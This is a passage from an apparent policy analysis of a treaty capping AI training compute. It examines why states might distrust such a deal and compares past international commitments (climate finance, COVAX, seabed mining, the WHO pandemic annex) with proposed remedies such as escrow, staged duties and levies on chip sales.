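A treaty could make matters worse by turning a temporary lead into a legal status, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for the five nuclear powers. Its duties would also be firmer than its benefits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, would commit its parties to a cap on compute, but its article on sharing AI's benefits calls only for good-faith collaboration.

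Dennis and colleagues describe a more cynical possibility, in which a frontier state imposes new controls on a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offers to ease them in exchange for a signature. The recipient would get back only what it could have bought before. In the signing condition, this is X presented as S. The host's package could be criticized on these grounds, because $200m of the $260m comes from keeping its chip supply. Members can reply that the chips are dangerous without inspections, but that reply works only if they also accept inspections at home.

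Stauffacher expects most nations to reject a treaty that looks like "pulling up the ladder", but argues that a narrow treaty need not create a hierarchy. Duties based on what a system can do would apply equally to American, Chinese and European developers. He also thinks that adapting open models to local languages, farming and health would bring most of the development benefits at a fraction of the cost of training new ones. If so, Barbados would give up almost nothing by accepting a limit on frontier training.

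The hierarchy also exists without a treaty. When Washington ordered controls on Anthropic's models in June, foreign customers had no vote and no right to notice. A treaty could give them both. If it also capped all developers at the same level, those in other countries could catch up with the leaders, which they may never do in an open race.

These replies are more convincing for Barbados than for India, which has the engineers and the market to pursue frontier AI. Under the superintelligence draft, the leaders would keep their existing models, their control of chip-making and their seats on the council. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could use its large market to demand better terms, including the means to develop frontier systems itself. If members met that demand in full, another country would gain the capability that the treaty is meant to limit. Hosted access to the leaders'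 models and a seat on the council would be safer, but India might reasonably feel that this treats it as a junior partner.

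## Would the promises be kept?

In its first year after signing, the compute host in the earlier examples would hand over a register of its chips, admit inspectors and turn away customers worth $300m a year. The extra chips, cheap loan or rent that members offered in exchange would arrive over the following decade, from governments that voters can replace and companies that can change their plans. Once the host has done its part, the others have less reason to do theirs. A host that foresees this may refuse to sign, even though both sides would gain from the deal. Economists call this a commitment problem.

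If the payments stopped, leaving would not restore what the host had given up. Its old customers would have signed leases elsewhere, and the other members would still know where its chips were. A small state risks much less, because it could close its $1m treaty office.

### The $100bn climate goal

In 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100bn a year by 2020 to help developing countries deal with climate change. They missed the goal in 2020 and 2021. According to the OECD's *Developed countries materially surpassed their USD 100 billion climate finance commitment* (2024), they first met it in 2022, with $115.9bn. The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) puts the total at $136.7bn in 2024, of which low-income countries received only $9.6bn. The rich countries had not divided the goal among themselves, so when the total fell short, no single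 government had clearly broken its promise.

These totals mostly count commitments, which are promises to pay for particular projects. In *The Climate Finance Files*, Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026) traced the payments. They excluded $35.1bn of export credits and private finance, which left $101.6bn of public money for 2024, and found payments of $60.4bn. Another $13bn to $16bn was probably still on its way, because donors often pay years after they commit.

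Most countries' own multi-year pledges then expired in 2025. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, found that only five countries had made new ones, of which only the United Kingdom was a major donor. Pledges for the next few years come to $11.7bn a year, down from about $40bn. The United States has withdrawn from international climate efforts altogether.

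According to *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker* (Thwaites, 2026), the UN's Adaptation Fund, which depends mainly on voluntary pledges, missed its $300m yearly target in 2023, 2024 and 2025. *Adaptation Fund Mobilizes $50 Million* (Lee, 2026) reported the total from November's climate summit as of 17 November. The fund also receives 2 percent of the proceeds from one kind of carbon trading, and no parliament has to approve this income each year. That share has raised $222m, against $1.9bn in pledges.

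### COVAX and the vaccine shortage

COVAX was a scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines jointly and share them among countries. Gavi ran its purchasing, and 193 participants joined. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered just under 1 billion, according to an independent evaluation, *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain et al., 2023). Poorer participants received 833 million doses, close to their target of 950 million, but most arrived late in the year. COVAX supplied 79 percent of all the doses that low-income countries received.

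COVAX's main supplier for poorer countries was the Serum Institute of India. In spring 2021, during a huge wave of infections, India's government reserved the company's vaccines for Indians. Seth Berkley, then Gavi's chief executive, told Michigan Public (2021) that 350 million expected doses had disappeared. Gavi and the Gates Foundation had helped pay for the company's extra capacity, but their contracts could not override the Indian government's decision.

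Rich countries had meanwhile signed their own contracts with manufacturers. COVAX's designers expected this but, according to Cooper and colleagues, underestimated how far governments would put their own populations first. Deliveries picked up in the last months of 2021, partly because of doses the United States bought or donated. According to Down To Earth's *COVID vaccines pillar COVAX to wind down by year end*, the WHO also blamed a lack of cash reserves for limiting COVAX's early contracts, though the evaluators could not tell whether earlier cash would have brought earlier doses.

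COVAX closed at the end of 2023 after delivering nearly 2 billion doses, according to Gavi (2023). By then, 57 percent of people in the lower-income countries it supported had received two doses, compared with 67 percent worldwide.

A treaty that promised to help repair hospitals after an AI-assisted attack could fail in the same way. If one attack hit hospitals in Ohio and Peru in the same week, American engineers would probably go to Ohio first.

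### The seabed technology that rich countries took back

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treated deep-seabed minerals as the common heritage of mankind. It would have required companies mining them to sell their technology on fair commercial terms to developing countries and to the Enterprise, an international mining company, if those buyers could not get it on the open market. The United States refused to sign, and most other industrial countries stayed out.

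Almost all of the first 60 countries to ratify were developing ones. The sixtieth did so in November 1993, so the convention would take effect a year later without most of the states that could mine or pay. In July 1994, at the rich countries' insistence, governments adopted a new agreement that cancelled the technology duty, ended the members' duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine, and reserved a council seat for the world's largest economy, the United States.

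The change led most industrial countries to join, but the US Senate has still not approved the convention. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under American law rather than the convention.

Developing countries lost less than this suggests, because nobody was close to mining the deep seabed in 1994. They also kept control over fish and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from their coasts, which for many of them was the convention's most valuable provision. No foreign parliament had to fund it. In an AI treaty, the right to vote on the compute threshold would have the same advantage over a promised grant, as long as the powerful members could not rewrite the voting rules later.

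### The unfinished pandemic annex

After COVAX, many developing countries wanted legal guarantees. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left an annex for later. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get vaccines and medicines in return. Under Article 12, participating manufacturers would sign binding contracts giving the WHO rapid access during a pandemic to a target of 20 percent of their production as they made it, with at least half of that donated.

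Article 12 also requires every part of the system to start at the same time, so a country would not have to share viruses under it while waiting for the vaccine contracts. The drawback is that the hardest question delays everything else. MyJoyOnline reports that countries must adopt the annex before they can sign the agreement, which then needs 60 ratifications.

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that more than 80 countries proposed standard contracts in December 2025. The European Union and other industrialised countries objected that applying full contractual duties from the earliest stage of research could slow the work and burden small companies. In May 2026, the assembly gave negotiators another year.

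Pakistan rejected "voluntary contributions or goodwill assistance" as a substitute for contracts, according to Cullinan's report from the September round, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026). That round ended without consensus (Ramakrishnan, *WHO*, 2026). On 13 November, governments again promised to finish the PABS annex in time for the May 2027 assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

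Contracts may also give poor countries less leverage than they hope. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, points out that a manufacturer can often get the same pathogen from another source, and that proving which sample it used may be impractical. He would enforce vaccine sharing when governments authorise and buy the vaccines. Compute hosts have a similar weakness, because a developer that one host turns away can try another.

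### Why some promises held

| Promise | Who owed it | Recipients' control over spending | Recipients' right to hold back | Payers' own gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone fund | Each rich member, by a fixed scale | Half the committee | Some protection if help falls short | Large | Paid for over thirty years, though the new budget is well below the estimated need |
| Climate finance | Rich countries as a group | Varies by fund | A similar clause, but few duties to suspend | Spread out and slow | Two years late |
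| COVAX | Voluntary donors, and companies under contract | Little in the design | None | Small until their own people had vaccines | Under half the 2021 target |
| Seabed technology | Mining companies | A share in the seabed body's votes | Little, with no mining under way | None | Cancelled in 1994 |
| Pandemic annex | Manufacturers that sign contracts | Still under negotiation | Nothing starts until everything does | Faster access to samples | Unfinished |

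Whether promises are kept seems to depend most on the payers' self-interest. Americans stood to gain from protecting the ozone layer even if they acted alone, while mining companies would have gained nothing by handing technology to a competitor. COVAX fits too, since donations grew once rich countries had enough doses for themselves.

A fixed scale of contributions lets everyone see who has not paid, but it does not force anyone to pay. The UN sets its regular dues by a formula, yet the United States owed about $2bn of them in early 2026. Control over spending mainly protects recipients from having funders' priorities imposed on them, and it gives them a formal position from which to object.

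The evidence that a right to suspend duties helps get promises kept is mixed. The 1992 UN climate convention, like the ozone treaty's amended Article 5, makes poor countries' performance of their duties depend on finance and technology from rich ones, and the money still came late. But poor countries initially had so few duties under the climate treaties that suspending them threatened nobody, whereas a compute host that stopped inspections would threaten everyone. Five cases are also too few to separate these causes, particularly since the ozone fund had all of them.

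### Who would be making the promises about AI?

Most of what an AI treaty could offer, from Nvidia's chips to Anthropic's models, belongs to companies. A treaty binds states, so the American government would have to pass a law or sign a contract before Barbados could rely on anything from Anthropic. Even a contract would not have kept Anthropic's best models running under the export controls of June 2026.

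An American president would also need two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. The Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999 and still has not approved the Law of the Sea Convention, which it received in 1994. A president can join some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can leave them just as easily. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

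Rules on chips have changed faster still. Under the AI diffusion rule, the worldwide licensing system of January 2025, eighteen allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, and countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. About 120 countries in between, including Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, could import only limited numbers. In May, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

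Between those dates, in April, Washington stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to satisfy earlier American rules. It reversed that decision in July. In January 2026, it opened the way for sales of the more powerful H200 to China, ten months before the rule on remote access.

All of these changes, whether they helped or hurt hosts, make American threats and rewards harder to believe. Suppose exclusion would cost the example host $200m a year, so members need to pay it $60m. If the host thinks there is an even chance that Washington will soon drop the embargo, the threat is worth only $100m, and the payment has to rise to $160m. If it also expects to receive only 59 cents of every dollar promised, the share of promised climate finance that Rivera and colleagues could trace, members would have to promise about $270m. That share is probably too low, since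 some of the climate money was still to come, but a host has no better record to go by.

### Money in escrow

Members could pay in advance into an escrow account held by a neutral body, which would release the money as the host carried out its duties. In January 1981, the United States moved nearly $8bn of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The transfers went ahead once Algeria had confirmed that 52 American hostages had left Iran, so neither side had to trust the other.

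The hostages had to leave only once, but a host has to admit inspectors every year. At 4 percent interest, paying a host $60m a year for ten years would need a deposit of about $487m. Deposits for ten hosts would total $4.9bn, nearly as much as donors have pledged to the ozone fund since it began, and few parliaments would vote for that in one budget.

A two-year deposit would cost about $113m per host. It would not guarantee the whole bargain, but it would cover the host while it complained, found new customers or waited out the twelve months the superintelligence draft requires before a state can leave. Gavi has done something similar on a larger scale by setting aside $500m to buy vaccines early in the next pandemic.

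Escrow still requires someone to decide when to release the money. It gives the host little protection if donors can veto each payment, and it gives donors none if the host can draw on it freely. It also works poorly for chips, which lose value in storage, and not at all for access to models that do not yet exist.

### Duties in stages

Both sides could instead move in small steps, so that neither loses much if the other stops. The host might declare its chips and get part of the cheap loan, then admit inspectors and get the rest. It would turn evaders away last, because it would lose the most by doing so.

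A declaration of chips is hard to undo, and a host that fears sabotage or bombing might refuse to hand over a full list at the start. In 2019, Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed that a state submit a complete declaration of its nuclear weapons in encrypted form, then reveal it piece by piece. Inspectors could confirm that each piece matched the original, so the state could not rewrite its list halfway through. If the method were applied to chips, inspectors would still need other evidence to find a data centre left off the original list.

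Staging also leaves the danger in place for longer. A frontier training run takes 90 days in the earlier calculation, so a dozen could take place in a host that spent three years moving through the stages. Members could shorten this period by asking for cameras in the largest data centres first and leaving universities and banks until later.

### Contracts and regular funding

A treaty body could sign contracts directly with cloud providers and developers, as the WHO would with vaccine makers. If a company broke its contract, an arbitrator could award damages, which courts in more than 170 countries must enforce under a 1958 convention. But companies usually insist on a clause that excuses them when their own government forbids delivery. India's export halt and Washington's order to Anthropic were both such bans, so the contract would need to require compensation even in those cases, and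 the company would charge more for the risk.

Love's argument about vaccines suggests a second way to enforce companies' promises. Governments could let a developer sell in their markets only if it keeps its promises to other members. Barbados could not do this alone, but a developer would hesitate to lose the Nigerian, Indonesian and Brazilian markets to save a few million dollars in cloud credits.

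Under regular replenishment, donors agree on a new budget every few years. At each scheduled round, recipients can demand more, but donors can also offer less. Members could stagger the pledges so that they do not all expire together, as most climate pledges did in 2025.

A levy on chip sales would avoid the repeated votes. At the quarterly revenue Nvidia reported in November, a 0.1 percent levy on its sales would raise about $460m a year, enough to cover the $88m small-state package and $60m for each of six hosts. Washington would have to impose the levy, and a treaty fund that depended on chip sales would lose income whenever members restricted those sales.

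### When the recipient breaks the deal

Members also have reason to distrust hosts. A host could take the chips and the loan, then leave or cheat, as North Korea did with its nuclear promises, and money already spent is hard to recover.

If a package only just makes signing worthwhile, the host would still be tempted to cheat. Suppose a developer offered the host $100m above the market rate for one secret run, and inspectors had a 50 percent chance of catching it. If getting caught would cost the host five years of benefits, the package would have to be worth at least $40m a year more than the break-even amount to remove the financial incentive to cheat. With a 90 percent chance of detection, about $22m a year would be enough.

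Members can also hold back part of the reward. If they owed the host 12,700 extra B300 chips, they could deliver about 2,500 a year for five years. One year's delivery alone would take about 15 months to finish a 10^26 FLOP run, compared with about three months for the whole batch. If the host broke the rules, its cheap loan could revert to the market rate, costing it up to $60m a year without anyone having to impose a sanction.

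The safeguards for donors and hosts can work against each other. If a donor pays late and the host sends inspectors home, members may respond with an embargo, and a dispute about money will have interrupted monitoring. A late grant for refrigerators might mean a few more tonnes of CFCs, but three months without inspectors is long enough to train a frontier model. A host could therefore have the right to draw on the escrow account as soon as a payment is late, and to suspend its other duties if the account is empty, but it would have to keep the cameras on.
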